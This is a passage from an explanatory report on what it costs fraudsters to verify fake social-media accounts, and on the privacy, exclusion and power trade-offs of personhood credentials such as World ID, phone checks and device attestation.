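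The table uses Surfshark's list prices to show how many likes or comments an account must sell just to pay for its verification.

| Cost of verifying one account | Likes it must sell | Comments it must sell |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (a US phone number) | 11 to 26 | 1 to 3 |
| $5 | 200 to 500 | 18 to 54 |
| $30 (the 2023 price of a World ID) | 1,200 to 3,000 | 105 to 323 |

An account that has sold 500 likes is easy to spot. BoostLikes, the careful farm in the honeypot study, charged 19 cents a like, and its typical account had liked only 63 pages. Even if customers had paid for all 63 likes, the account would have earned about $12, enough to cover a $5 credential but not a $30 one. Expensive credentials and group detection therefore reinforce each other, because a seller who pays more for an account has to sell more likes from it, which gives the platform more evidence.

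A seller who uses a language model spends little on writing comments, so accounts become the main expense and their price matters more.

The credential's price matters much less where platforms seldom close fake accounts, as on TikTok in the purchase experiment. If an account lasts for years, its owner can spread a $5 price over thousands of likes. If the credential expired every month, the owner would have to pay monthly instead of once.

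The privacy protections also make each bought credential more useful to a fraudster. One $5 credential could open an account on each of ten platforms, at 50 cents an account. If one platform banned its account, the protections would keep the other nine from learning that their accounts came from the same credential.

Phone verification is already a weak version of this system, and another limit is that its price varies by country. The University of Cambridge team that tracks these prices favours regulating SIM cards and enforcing ID checks to make fake accounts more expensive, according to Euronews (2025). Prices are higher in Japan and Australia, which have such checks, but fraudsters can create Facebook and Instagram accounts where verification is cheap and use them to target people elsewhere. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so operators there need local ones. If a worldwide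 platform accepted several credentials, fraudsters would likewise choose the cheapest.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

Critics of World ID object mainly to the iris scans, since people can't change their eyes if the data leaks. An analysis from the National Defense University in Washington warns that whoever controlled the Orbs could track people across borders, and that hostile states might secretly acquire World IDs. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects to companies paying people for such data. Regulators in several countries have investigated or restricted the project, though some have since lifted their bans.

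World replies that its cryptography lets people prove a fact without revealing anything else. McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, reported that World released free software for building such proofs in September 2026, which outsiders can inspect. Inspecting that code can't show what happens inside a particular Orb. Adler and colleagues similarly think that the project's publication of its hardware designs helps but does not settle whether the devices are trustworthy. They don't endorse World ID, and they point out that a credential need not involve biometrics. They also acknowledge that websites could still track a credential's holder in other ways, such as by browser fingerprint.

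Device checks can shut out people with old phones. A phone running Android 13 or later needs a security update from the past year to get Google's strictest verdict, according to Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*. Apps can choose to accept the ordinary verdict instead. Credentials based on government documents would exclude other people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official ID. They suggest accepting several kinds of proof, keeping basic services open to people who have none, and giving people a way to recover a lost credential. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that digital identity may never be secure enough against exclusion, theft and coercion to support online voting. It explores alternatives such as "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person and each receives one anonymous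 token. Attending requires no documents or eye scans, but participants could still sell their tokens.

Issuers would also gain power over who can take part online. Google decides which Android devices to certify, and on Android 13 or later its checks work only for apps that its own store has installed or updated. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that Cloudflare has made itself the arbiter of which agents websites trust. Cloudflare bases its system on public IETF drafts, so other companies can check the same signatures. Two of them, Akamai and HUMAN Security, are involved in Amazon's preview. But a public standard doesn't determine whose list of trusted agents a website uses.

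Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and several competing issuers for personhood credentials, so that nobody depends on a single government or company. But each additional issuer that a platform accepts lets every person open another account. With three issuers, the click farm's 50 workers could have 150 accounts, and an order for 1,000 likes would take 334 people instead of 1,000.
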